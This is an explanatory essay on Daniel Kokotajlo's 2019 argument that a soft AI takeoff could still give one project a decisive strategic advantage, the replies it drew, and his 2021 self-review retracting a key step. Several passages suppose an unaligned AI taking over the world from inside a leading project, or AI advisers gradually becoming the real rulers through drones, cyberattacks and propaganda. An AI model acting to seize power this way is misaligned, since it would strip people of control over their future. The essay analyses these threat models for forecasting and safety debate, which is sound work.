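# Daniel Kokotajlo's "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage" and his self-review

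## The 2019 argument that a gradual takeoff could still leave one project dominant

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later became widely known for the scenario *AI 2027*, posted *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* on 23 August 2019. The essay appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, and on its companion site, the Alignment Forum. Kokotajlo argues that one AI project could gain the power to take over the world even if AI improves smoothly and many projects share in the progress. In a January 2021 review of the essay, he said that a key step in this argument was wrong.

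The essay is part of a dispute about "takeoff", which the research group AI Impacts describes as AI going from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pictured this happening inside a single project. The project's AI would become good enough at AI research to improve itself, and the improved version would be even better at that research. This feedback loop, called the intelligence explosion, would put the project ahead of everyone else.

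Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a chapter on the decisive strategic advantage (DSA) that the winner would then hold. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary for a reading group on the book, gives his definition of a DSA as a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A project with a DSA can take over the world, whether or not it does.

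In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. A lead of a few months is plenty if takeoff lasts days, because the first project finishes before the second begins, but it looks trivial if takeoff lasts decades.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008, expected a gradual takeoff. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson had in mind something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, where gears lead to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and nobody can point to the moment when industrialization happened. The disagreement depended largely on whether there were still a few deep insights about AI that would put whoever found them far ahead. Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, doubted it. In a passage that Grace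 quotes, he said he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture make a huge difference relative to another.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), later made the gradualist case in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He stated it as a testable prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so growth would speed up sharply even in this "slow" takeoff. Christiano had already addressed the DSA in a guest note to Grace's summary, where he argued that a small group with a technological edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the edge is enormous. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought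 conceivable but unlikely.

Many readers inferred from views like these that nobody could come to dominate, because other projects would always be only slightly behind and coalitions would hold the front-runner in check. Kokotajlo disputes that inference, but not the gradual takeoff itself. He grants that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", a slogan he had heard from Christiano the week before, and this is what he means by soft takeoff. He relies on the slogan rather than on a model of Hanson's or Christiano's test of doubling times. At the speeds it names, a century of industrial change would take between one and ten years.

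Even so, Kokotajlo puts the chance that a single project or a single AI will be able to gain a DSA at 30% or more, though he gives no calculation for that number. He introduces the essay as an argument by analogy to historical cases, and at best one argument among many. Readers disputed several of its premises in the comments.

Kokotajlo worries that an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might conquer the world from inside the leading project. He does not expect a human group to do so. He also sees a hopeful version, in which a project with an aligned AI declines to take over and instead helps, for instance, the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized projects.

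### Thirty years of military technology

To work out how far ahead a project would have to be, Kokotajlo turns to the history of war and borrows a scale from chess. Elo ratings turn the difference between two players into a probability of winning. If the stronger player is D points ahead, that player's chance is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With D = 400 this comes to 1/1.1, or about 91%, which Kokotajlo rounds to 90%. Strictly, this is an expected score, which counts a draw as half a win. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

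He then rates countries as if they were players. In 1941 the Axis powers might have stood about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which by the formula gives them a 15% chance of winning. Germany in 1939 stood perhaps 400 points above Poland, and Poland at least 400 above Luxembourg, so Germany would have beaten Luxembourg about 99 times in 100. Most important for the argument, Kokotajlo imagines all of 1939 Germany arriving in 1910 and rates it about 400 points above the entire world of that year.

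Nobody can check such ratings. A chess player earns a rating over many games, and the Germany of 1939 never fought the world of 1910, so the numbers do little more than make a guess precise enough to argue about. With that scale Kokotajlo states the first of his claims in two forms:

- **Claim 1A.** On several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest nation-state would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier.
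- **Claim 1B.** Several times in the same period, a single country was strong enough to have conquered the whole world as it stood three decades before.

His best evidence is naval. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, newer ships did the same to the steamships about a decade later, and the *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, eventually did it again. By "obsolete" he means that one ship of the new type could defeat the entire combined fleet of the old. If that is even roughly right, ten years of progress was enough for supremacy at sea, and thirty would be more than enough. He makes a similar claim about aircraft, writing that in a dogfight between planes built thirty years apart, only the supply of ammunition would limit the newer side.

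Ships and planes cannot govern a continent, so Kokotajlo also turns to colonialism, in which small, technologically advanced nations regularly beat sprawling empires and coalitions. He thinks any of the great powers of 1910, or the United States, could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in the way, and that the same was true forty years earlier and forty years later. These cases do show that superior technology can lead to rule over territory. They provide less support for the thirty-year figure, because the societies Europe colonized were not equivalent to Europe thirty years earlier. That figure therefore rests mainly on the evidence from weapons and the thought experiment about Germany. Kokotajlo says he is no historian but feels fairly confident.

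No country ever got thirty years ahead. A handful of nations shared the lead throughout and kept one another in check. Kokotajlo concludes that a great power thirty years ahead of the others could have taken over the world.

**Claim 2** applies this to the future. If progress runs s times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a project needs a lead of 30/s years, which is 3 years at 10x and 0.3 years (about three and a half months) at 100x. This assumes that the value of a lead depends only on how much progress fits into it. For knowledge, that is almost what faster progress means. For military power, it also requires factories and armies to speed up along with laboratories, since a design that is three months ahead can't win a war until someone has built it in quantity.

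### How a project could lead without out-inventing the world

Kokotajlo imagines an opponent who replies that, to get that far ahead of everyone, one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. A superintelligence in a world of humans could do that. But in a soft takeoff, the opponent argues, the rest of the world is going through its own intelligence explosion, which as a whole will be faster than any single project's.

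Kokotajlo replies with a toy model in which many projects do research, each at its own rate. A project either publishes or hoards each idea it discovers, and it can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard. If P is the stock of public ideas and H is a project's hoard, the leader has P + H₁ ideas and its rival has P + H₂. The leader's lead in ideas is therefore H₁ − H₂. P cancels out, so the output of the rest of the world does not affect the lead.

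Kokotajlo gives no figures, but a hypothetical example shows how this could work. Suppose there are 100 projects. The leader finds 12 ideas a year, each of the others finds 10, and all of them publish half of what they find. After ten years there are 5,010 public ideas. The leader has hoarded 60 and each rival 50, so the leader can use 5,070 ideas and each rival 5,060. The gap grows by one idea a year, even though the leader has produced only about 1.2% of the world's discoveries. The rivals hold 4,950 hoarded ideas in total, but no rival can use the others' hoards.

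The gap widens only because the leader hoards ideas faster than the others. Kokotajlo assumes this and does not derive it, but the assumption is fairly modest. A project can hoard faster by being better at research or simply by being more secretive. In this example, a project that found 10 ideas a year and published none would soon overtake the leader.

The model also measures leads in ideas, while Claim 2 requires a lead in clock time, meaning the time the rival needs to reach the leader's current position. Kokotajlo later found that his error was in moving from one to the other.

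He names two things that the model leaves out. One is the intelligence explosion. A project that can use more ideas should find new ones faster, and he expects this to widen the gap much more quickly. In the simplest version, each project finds new ideas at a yearly rate of a times the number it can already use, and both hoard the same share h of what they find. A lead of D ideas then grows by h × a × D a year, so the lead grows exponentially. Researchers are still studying whether such feedback separates competitors for good, and RAND has modeled the conditions under which rival blocs converge or diverge irreversibly.

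The rivals might pool their 99 separate hoards, or shut the leader out of the public stock. Kokotajlo grants that trade does a little of this automatically, because a country that refuses to sell its technology earns less and so innovates less. But he expects coalitions for sharing AI research to be harder to form than trade blocs or embargoes. An economy runs on the separate actions of millions of people, whereas he thinks AI progress comes much more from rare, smart individuals talking face to face. If a coalition did succeed, he would count it as one more project, so one project could still gain a DSA. He seems a little uneasy about this, because by the same reasoning the entire world economy is a project with a DSA today. He falls back on a difference in control, since almost everyone takes part in the economy, while only a few people would run even a broad AI coalition. The other omission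 is that secrets get out.

### Leaks, spies and the need for money

Kokotajlo says ideas escape in three ways: people leak them, spies steal them, and companies sell or use products that others can easily copy. He then makes two claims about why these channels might not keep pace with the research.

**Claim 3** is that if research runs 10 to 100 times faster, leaks and successful thefts will not increase by the same factor. Kokotajlo expects only slightly more of them than today, because the people, the companies and governments they work in, and the internet infrastructure will be much the same. New AI tools might help either spies or the people guarding against them. He says he is not particularly confident and would love to see someone study the question in depth.

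If he is right, secrets are easier to keep when progress is faster. Suppose a project suffers one serious leak every two years on average, at random. Its chance of avoiding a leak is about 22% over the three years it needs at 10x, and about 86% over the 0.3 years it needs at 100x.

Kokotajlo's historical example is the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. If progress were ten times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a four-year lead would be worth forty years of progress at the older pace, well above the threshold. But much of the Soviet delay came from reactors, plutonium and engineering rather than secrecy, and that work would also speed up in a world where everything moves ten times faster. The case is good evidence that stolen plans don't let a rival catch up at once, but weaker evidence about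 how many years a lead would last in a soft takeoff.

In **Claim 4**, Kokotajlo applies the same argument to money. A project that hoards its ideas gives up the income from selling them, so it needs another source of funding. He sees no reason why the pressure to earn money quickly should rise 10 to 100 times along with the pace of research. AI companies in 2019 regularly went years without a profit. His example is DeepMind, which by his account had never made a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He thinks investors, a parent company or a government could fund a leading project for about five years while it kept leaks low enough for its lead to grow.

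If the lead peaks at three years and progress is 10 to 100 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution, that lead is equivalent to 30 to 300 years of Industrial Revolution progress. Kokotajlo thinks even 30 years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo's argument implies that hoarding should also have tempted countries during the Industrial Revolution, and he recalls that it did tempt England. Parliament passed laws to keep the new machinery in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs got the blueprints and expertise past customs officials. Kokotajlo does not find the failure surprising, because England had to keep its secrets for thirty years or more and across an entire economy, which is much leakier than an AI project.

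### The "go quiet" scenario

Near the end of the essay, Kokotajlo describes how this might happen. Early in the acceleration, the leading AI companies "go quiet". Several of them get huge investments, or governments nationalize them and fund them almost without limit. The rest of the world goes on innovating, and the quiet companies use its public ideas while keeping their own secret. Every project speeds up, the leading one most of all. It starts a year ahead of the second-best, which he thinks is a normal gap for technology projects, especially the rare ones with massive funding. Midway through, spying, sales and leaks cut the lead to six months. By then, he writes, progress is so fast that a six-month lead is like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution.

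That last figure, 15 to 150 years, is wrong on his own premises. Half a year at 10x to 100x speed equals 5 to 50 years of progress. Reaching 15 to 150 years would require 30x to 300x, three times the speeds in the slogan. The table compares the leads he mentions with the thirty-year threshold.

| Speed relative to the Industrial Revolution | Lead needed for 30 years' worth of progress | Worth of a six-month lead | Worth of a one-year lead | Worth of a three-year lead |
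|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| 30x | 1 year | 15 years | 30 years | 90 years |
| 60x | 6 months | 30 years | 60 years | 180 years |
| 100x | 3.6 months | 50 years | 100 years | 300 years |

A six-month lead is enough only if the speed is 60x or more. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across the slogan's range of 10x to 100x, the chance of that is about 22%. The original one-year lead would have been enough from 30x upward, which has a chance of about 52%. Under that assumption, the leaks and sales in the middle of the story cut the leader's chances by more than half.

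Kokotajlo considers it "reasonably likely" that the leader in this scenario could take over, though he says a takeover is not guaranteed and perhaps not even probable. With the arithmetic corrected, that judgment depends heavily on the pace. At 10x, the bottom of Christiano's range, the project would need a lead six times as long as the one Kokotajlo gives it.

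## What readers objected to in 2019 and how Kokotajlo replied

Kokotajlo wrote the essay in a hurry, for a blogging day at a summer program, and readers raised many objections. When AI Impacts republished it on 11 September 2019, he included a note thanking Christiano in particular for his feedback and promising a much improved version within two weeks. He never posted one, because while working on his reply he found a different mistake that he thought no commenter had noticed.

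### Trade and money

Christiano objected that most AI progress came from computing power, energy, data and other software rather than from rare individuals with insights, and that this would become more true as AI grew into a larger part of the economy. A project has to buy those things, so it needs something to sell. The ambitious AI projects of 2019 could get by without trading only because they made little that anyone would pay for. Christiano argued that once AI became really valuable, projects that traded would progress far faster than those that used their inventions only in-house. He thought this would hold even if every idea were public, because research also needs physical capital.

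He also objected that in Kokotajlo's toy model each project can use only the public ideas and its own hoard, whereas companies routinely pay to use one another's private technology. Such licensing can change the result completely. In the earlier example of 100 projects, the 99 rivals hold 4,950 hoarded ideas between them after ten years. If they license these to one another, each of them can use 9,960 ideas, while a leader that stays out of the market can use only 5,070.

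Kokotajlo answered that a coalition of rivals would have to keep its ideas away from the leader, who would otherwise free-ride on the coalition's research. That would take a nearly universal embargo, and a coalition strong enough to enforce one could annex the leading project or shut it down. A weaker coalition would have to put a few chief executives and boards in control to prevent leaks. He also doubted that the rivals would unite, since the second to tenth most powerful countries could gang up on the first but usually don't. He expected two or three blocs of almost equal strength instead.

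Christiano asked why the leader could spy on everyone else when they couldn't spy on the leader. Kokotajlo replied that a large part of the world contains many people who might leak or sell a secret, whereas a single corporation can keep its secrets, though with difficulty. This is a good answer if the opponent is most of the world economy, but much weaker if the opponents are the two or three blocs he expected, since each might guard its secrets about as well as the leader does. Stealing ideas also wouldn't give the leader chips or electricity.

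The two also disagreed about how long a project could run on outside funding. Kokotajlo accepted that a project that sells nothing loses out in the long run, but said that investors and parent companies often fund one for years. Rapid growth makes such funding harder to sustain. If the world economy doubles every year, a funder whose wealth stays the same will have only an eighth of its original share after three years. During the discussion, Kokotajlo came to see this as a strong objection. He wrote that people who could afford such a project one year would be "paupers by comparison" with those funding AI research the next, and that the lead of a project that hoards its technology would shrink along with its relative funding. This was a large concession on Claim 4, his claim that the pressure to earn money would not rise with the pace of research.

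He then suggested that a government could tax the booming economy to fund a secret AI project, which could use every public idea without publishing its own. The project's budget would grow with the AI sector, so it would not fall behind the companies whose taxes funded it.

Christiano agreed that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He still doubted that a company could do it. To own more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would have to account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and he thought it would then be more like a coalition of states. He added that if the project was merely larger than any other, its size could matter so much only if the market was failing on a gigantic scale, and the discussion should focus on why. Kokotajlo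 replied that he had meant more computing power than any single rival. He wasn't sure what Christiano meant about market failure and asked him to clarify.

By then their views had moved closer. Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive strategic advantage was significantly more likely if a nation-state got involved. His tax-funded project solves the money problem, but a rival government can tax its own boom too, so tax funding does not explain how one state would get far ahead of another.

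### Selling AI without giving away the methods

Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, also doubted that a secretive company could fund its research. He reasoned that if AI research made the economy grow 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, at least a tenth of world output would probably go into that research. He argued that even Google could not invest that much without trying to make some short-term profits.

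Kokotajlo wondered whether AI might speed up AI research for a while without much effect on the wider economy, as deep learning had done over the previous five years. Wei Dai thought this possible only if progress depended more on insights than on computing power, and if the leading projects were willing to forgo short-term profits. He was unsure about the first condition and did not believe the second would hold.

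But Wei Dai offered Kokotajlo what he considered a stronger argument. A company could sell AI services rather than software or hardware that customers could copy, and it could forbid customers from using the services for AI research. Google already made money from its search algorithms without revealing them. Kokotajlo liked the idea. A company could make money from its technology while keeping it secret, so it wouldn't need to "go quiet" at all. However, every competitor can do the same, so Wei Dai's suggestion doesn't explain why the leader's lead would grow. Christiano had raised this problem when he asked how the leader would differ from all the other companies that keep their technology private and charge for its use.

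Seven years later, several leading AI companies work much as Wei Dai described. Anthropic, for instance, earns billions of dollars a year by selling access to its Claude models while keeping the models themselves.

This evidence is mixed for Claim 4. Kokotajlo was right that an AI company can operate at a loss. But the leading companies now spend many billions of dollars a year, far more than DeepMind was losing in 2019. A company that sold nothing would save the cost of serving customers, but its funders would have to pay for all of its research, so they would need to be much richer than in 2019.

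Selling access to a model can also help rivals copy it. A rival can collect the model's answers in bulk and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. This can transfer much of what the model can do without revealing its code or how the company trained it. American AI companies have complained about distillation. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used it on OpenAI's models. Distillation does not remove the need for computing power, which Christiano had stressed, because the rival still needs chips to train on the answers.

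A rival can distill only the models it can query, so a company can still hoard while it sells by keeping a stronger model for its own research. Wei Dai was therefore right about the money, but his method protects a company's techniques better than it protects the abilities of the models on sale.

One commenter suggested that fast progress might make outright theft less useful. During the Industrial Revolution, thirty years gave people plenty of time to understand stolen designs. If the same amount of progress takes only three years, or 0.3, thieves may not have time to learn to use the leader's code as skillfully as the leader does. Another reader expected this learning to speed up along with everything else, partly through automated testing. The two agreed that the answer depends on how quickly engineers can develop an intuition for unfamiliar systems, but nobody in the discussion had evidence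 about that.

### Can something small take over the world?

Kokotajlo based his thirty-year threshold on great powers and applied it to AI projects. A commenter pointed out that the largest countries' economies were already not far from the size of the world economy, whereas a project with a billion dollars a year was about 1/100,000 of it. Matching the world economy takes three doublings for a country that starts at an eighth of it, but about seventeen for a project that starts at 1/100,000. The commenter concluded that the thirty-year figure did not apply to small actors.

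Another reader compared the project to a company that travels thirty years back in time. An aircraft manufacturer might not be able to build much in the past, because it would need materials and parts that other companies had not yet invented. Similarly, an AI company might be thirty years of progress ahead in software but have the same hardware as everyone else. The reader thought Kokotajlo's claims still held, partly because AI has more uses than most technologies.

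Kokotajlo granted that the threshold should vary with size. He guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably take over the world of 1920, but was less sure about the world of 1970. But he rejected income as a measure of how close someone is to taking over. By his estimate, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and population, and ruled it three years later. Francisco Pizarro did the same in Peru. Kokotajlo warned that he had not looked up these numbers.

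He developed the point in a 2020 essay on three precedents for takeover: Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who captured important ports around the Indian Ocean. He argued against what he called a simplistic model of military conflict, in which anyone who wants to take over the world needs more power than the rest of it combined. None of the three men had nearly that much power, and they succeeded with little help from home. Kokotajlo credits better technology, though not overwhelmingly better, and skill in strategy and diplomacy. The Spanish and Portuguese also had experience with this kind of conquest, which their victims had never faced. The conquerors turned local people into soldiers too, and Kokotajlo put the share of native allies in Cortés's army at 98%.

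He concludes that better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda might be enough for an AI to take over, without any godlike inventions. He imagines a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them, and the advisers gradually become the real rulers.

The main criticism, made by the LessWrong writer Matthew Barnett among others, was that the conquests in the Americas owed much to smallpox and other infections from Europe, which devastated the peoples there. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He also argued that disease could not have weakened the American empires by more than about 90%, so if a small force could beat a society 10,000 times its size with the help of disease, it could still beat one 1,000 times its size without it. Barnett thought that a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its strength, because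 its chain of command collapses.

Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew it after reading three long histories, and said in a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion hadn't changed. But Afonso, the example he uses to rule out disease, made the most limited conquest of the three, because he took ports rather than the empires behind them. Some readers also thought Kokotajlo had underestimated the technological gap in the Americas, where horses alone gave the Spanish a great advantage.

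A commenter on the 2020 essay offered a case that suited his argument better. The British East India Company sent Robert Clive to Bengal to set up a trading post and told him to stay out of local politics. Instead, Clive persuaded the commander of the ruler's army to change sides at the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and the company later gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. A private corporation had taken control of a rich and populous territory, and its success didn't depend on an epidemic.

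These cases are good evidence that a small group can conquer a much larger society. They don't support the thirty-year figure, because neither the conquistadors nor Clive won by being a particular number of years ahead. If Kokotajlo relies on them, he has to accept that a project's chances depend on things like allies, experience and surprise, which the calculation in Claim 2 can't measure.

### Fuel, Afghanistan and simultaneous advantages

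Another commenter objected to the thought experiment in which the Germany of 1939 arrives in 1910. The commenter said that Germany relied on trade and supplies that did not exist in 1910, and that tsarist Russia could not have sold it what the Soviet Union did. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could conquer western Europe before its economy collapsed and then use the industry there, or else reorganize within a year or two. The commenter answered that Germany lacked the reserves of fuel and munitions to complete the conquest, and that European industry in 1910 could not have made enough fuel or steel to keep its forces going. Kokotajlo called himself "just an armchair general" and said the commenter might be right.

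The German army would not have stopped entirely, since much of it still moved by horse and rail. But its tanks and aircraft, which needed the most fuel, were a large part of its advantage over the armies of 1910. Another reader, drawing on Martin van Creveld's history of military logistics, *Supplying War*, added that earlier European armies could live off the land and use captured equipment, but by the First World War weapons and railways differed too much for that. An army from the future would have the same trouble, only more severely. These objections remove most of the support for Claim 1's most vivid example, but they don't refute the claim, which also rests on ships and colonial wars.

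A third reader also questioned the naval evidence. The reader recalled that whenever a new type of battleship appeared, every country with enough industry switched to it and the race started over. That suggests a lasting lead comes more from being able to build the new technology than from thinking of it first.

The commenter who raised the fuel problem also brought up Afghanistan. When the United States invaded in 2001, most of the serious weapons there dated from the Soviet war that ended in 1989, so the commenter considered the invasion a close match for the thirty-year gap. It still ended in political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about the case but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

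American forces overthrew the Taliban government within months, so the technological lead won the initial war. But it did not provide lasting control at a level of expense and casualties Americans would accept. A DSA requires complete domination, so the case counts against any threshold based only on who would win the battles. It is weaker evidence about an AI that could also govern, or one that cared less about expense and casualties than the United States did.

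The same commenter doubted that only one actor at a time could hold a DSA. Several AIs might each have a chance to take over at different times and not act on it because they were unsure of success. Two might have the chance at once, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both had enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction. Kokotajlo liked this point. The nuclear comparison is imperfect, because the two countries could destroy each other but neither could rule the other. Two actors could both hold a DSA if each would win by striking first, which would give each a strong reason to do so.

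Another commenter gave an example of how such a moment might arise. In it, someone builds an AI that is good only at nuclear strategy and adds 1,000 Elo points to the side that uses it. Between otherwise equal powers, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 99.7%. Many companies might be able to build the program, but only a country with a large arsenal could use it, and the first such country to get it would hold a temporary DSA. The commenter thought that even this country would probably not risk a first strike.

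## The self-review of January 2021 and the vote on the post

Kokotajlo explained his mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which he published on 10 January 2021. LessWrong users were about to vote on the best posts of 2019, and his essay was among the candidates. He advised against including it in the collection. He restated the argument in an improved form before explaining what was wrong with it.

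### The argument restated

The new version has six steps:

1. Soft takeoff and DSA mean roughly what they meant in 2019. The question is how likely it is that somebody gains a DSA if takeoff is soft, whether or not they use it.
2. In a soft takeoff, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a DSA.
3. A soft takeoff could therefore lead to a DSA if a project has such a lead at the beginning and keeps it for a few years.
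4. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and there could plausibly be one in AI research.
5. There is a reasonable chance that the leader would keep its lead for a few years.
6. So there is a reasonable chance of a DSA in a soft takeoff.

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a project could build up a lead by hoarding its ideas. The new version of his argument assumes the project already has a lead and requires only that the lead last, which seems less demanding.

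He stood by step 2 and added an older historical comparison. He thought that a thirty-year lead in technology was not enough for a DSA during much of human history, but that it plausibly has been since the Industrial Revolution. He took this as evidence that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. Comparing two periods can suggest that the necessary lead shrinks, but can't show that it does so in proportion.

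He also stood by step 4, although he said he hadn't investigated either step in detail. In November 2019, while working on the rewrite he had promised, he asked LessWrong readers how common it is for one organization to be at least three years ahead of its nearest competitor. He most wanted solid statistics, but he also asked for examples from technology companies and academic research, preferably ones that resembled advanced AI in some way, such as by having a feedback loop. He wasn't much interested in niches where nobody else wanted to compete.

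Readers suggested examples but supplied no statistics. One guessed that even a competitor with an unlimited budget would need more than three years to copy Google's search engine and the infrastructure behind it. Another claimed that a few specialists in computational discrete topology, a field used in large-scale analysis of maps and networks, had a lead of more than ten years. This claim is hard to check because the specialists had published almost nothing.

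A third example was Xerox PARC, a research laboratory. In the 1970s and early 1980s, each of its researchers had a personal computer, and the staff invented Ethernet and the desktop metaphor. PARC lost its lead when manufacturers began making so many personal computers that the laboratory could no longer have better equipment than its competitors' customers. This case supports step 4 but is awkward for step 5, because rapid progress in the rest of the industry wiped out the lead.

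Other readers warned that a long lead may just mean that nobody else is trying. NASA could be called fifty years ahead in sending people to the Moon, but only because hardly anyone thought it was worth the money. One reader pointed out that some commercial databases are far more efficient than any open-source equivalent, but attributed this to good design rather than a lead in technology.

These answers show that three-year leads exist, but not that they are common. Step 4 is easier to believe at the bottom of its range, 0.3 years, since that is less than four months. But Kokotajlo estimates that a lead this short is enough only at the highest speed in his range.

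For step 5, Kokotajlo made a table of factors that might shorten or lengthen a lead. Lost sales, leaks and spying, which he had already discussed in 2019, might shorten it. It might lengthen because only the leader can use the ideas it hoards, and because big companies slow down competitors, for example by lobbying for regulations that make it harder to enter the market. A project known to be ahead also attracts talent and investment more easily, and its additional users may give it more data. Based on the table, the lead seemed more likely to lengthen than to shorten.

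As in 2019, he attributed the lack of any DSA during the Industrial Revolution to the difficulty of keeping a whole economy's secrets for decades. But the table left out something that made step 5 wrong.

### Ideas and years

Kokotajlo had confused the leader's ideas lead with its clock-time lead, the time the rival needs to reach the point where the leader is now. If the rival gains ideas at a steady rate, then

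clock-time lead = ideas lead ÷ number of ideas the rival gains per year

In his 2019 toy model, public ideas correctly canceled out of the lead measured in ideas, because both projects could use them. But they don't cancel out of the lead measured in clock time, because the rival advances with every idea that anyone publishes. If everyone innovates ten times faster, the leader needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

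If all projects hoard all their ideas, Kokotajlo says, they are like two identical cars accelerating on a highway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still reaches every point three seconds after the first.

Suppose that each project's stock of ideas doubles every three years, and that the leader has 2,000 ideas while the rival has 1,000. The rival will need three years to reach 2,000. By then the leader will have 4,000, so its lead in ideas will have doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, but the rival will still be three years behind. In this case Kokotajlo's old argument would work, because the leader keeps its three-year lead, and that lead is worth more and more as progress speeds up.

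In reality, projects also use many public ideas. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader discovers 10% of its ideas in-house and gets the other 90% from public discoveries. In the car analogy, a strong wind then provides 90% of the front car's acceleration and pushes both cars equally. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but they are soon moving so fast that the second car covers that distance in much less than three seconds.

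As a second illustration, suppose that most progress is public and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so a lead of 300 ideas is worth three years. Now the pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year. Even if the leader has doubled its lead to 600 ideas, the rival can gain that many in about seven months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 3,000 ideas, which would have been worth thirty years at the old pace. Kokotajlo therefore concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is, all else equal, almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

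How much of its lead a project loses depends on its in-house share, the fraction of its new ideas that it discovers itself and keeps. Kokotajlo's model assumes that each project makes progress in proportion to the ideas it can use. Suppose both projects hoard their discoveries, and the leader's in-house share stays at f while the pace of progress rises by a factor of k. Public ideas add the same amount to both projects, so only in-house discoveries widen the gap. The lead in ideas then grows by a factor of k^f, and the clock-time lead changes by a factor of about k^(f−1). The table shows the effect of a tenfold rise in pace on a lead that starts at 300 ideas, or three years.

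| In-house share | Ideas lead afterward | Clock-time lead afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 3 years |
| 50% | about 950 | about 11 months |
| 30% | about 600 | about 7 months |
| 10% | about 380 | about 4.5 months |

At ten times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, a project needs a three-year lead for a decisive strategic advantage. Only the project that gets nothing from public research still has a lead that long.

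One commenter asked whether gaining a DSA depends on the lead in ideas rather than in clock time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". He had assumed that a DSA comes from a clock-time lead, and that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up. He suspected that a better model would tie the DSA directly to the ideas lead. He wrote that it would be a great confirmation if data showed that the number of years needed for a DSA had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year.

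The commenter's suggestion makes the mistake easier to see. Suppose progress came at 100 ideas a year during the Industrial Revolution and comes at the same pace at the start of takeoff. Thirty years of progress is then 3,000 ideas. At 10 times the pace, the necessary lead of three years is also 3,000 ideas, as is the necessary lead of 0.3 years at 100 times the pace. On Kokotajlo's assumptions, the threshold is the same number of ideas at any speed. A project that is three years ahead when takeoff begins has a lead of 300 ideas, a tenth of what it needs. The original argument in effect counted those 300 ideas as 3,000, because it kept the lead at three years even after progress had become ten times faster.

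### Could anything make up for the shrinking lead?

Kokotajlo thought that the factors on the other side of his table would have to be very strong to overcome this effect. A commenter proposed one such factor, close to Kokotajlo's own Claim 3, which was that hoarding would be easier than in earlier periods of rapid growth because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as AI research. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but didn't know whether it would be enough. He felt comfortable predicting that a DSA was more likely this time than in the past, though he qualified the prediction with "probably".

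Better secrecy would give the leader only limited help, because its problem comes mostly from ideas that were never secret. Fewer leaks would keep more of the leader's discoveries in its hoard, but the rival would still gain everything the rest of the world publishes.

Another commenter asked what would happen if ideas in a field become harder to find as the field advances. Each new capability would improve quickly while discoveries were easy, then level off. Projects that started with different strengths would probably end up with different strengths too. The commenter distinguished a "broad" DSA, an advantage across many capabilities, from a "tall" one, an overwhelming advantage in a single important capability. Kokotajlo hadn't modeled this, but he believed ideas get harder to find and didn't think this strongly contradicted his model.

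The distinction exposes a weakness in counting ideas, since the count treats them all as equally useful. A lead of 300 ideas might be decisive if they all concerned breaking into computer systems, for example, and unimportant if they were scattered over a hundred fields. The same commenter later suggested that a project benefits less from a public idea than from one of its own, because its staff must first work out how to use the public one. Public ideas would then speed up both projects less, and in-house discoveries would count for more.

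### Kokotajlo's remaining doubts

Kokotajlo declared his original argument wrong but admitted to being confused. His corrected model implied that leads tend to disappear, yet he read history as full of rapid takeovers and sudden shifts in the balance of power, with power becoming more concentrated over time. He thought that if events had gone a little differently, one man might have ruled the whole world at some point in the twentieth century. A commenter added that western Europe's technological lead over other regions had given it something close to a DSA, if one counts the European powers as a single unit. This example fits the corrected model fairly well, because those powers were rivals and none got far enough ahead of the others.

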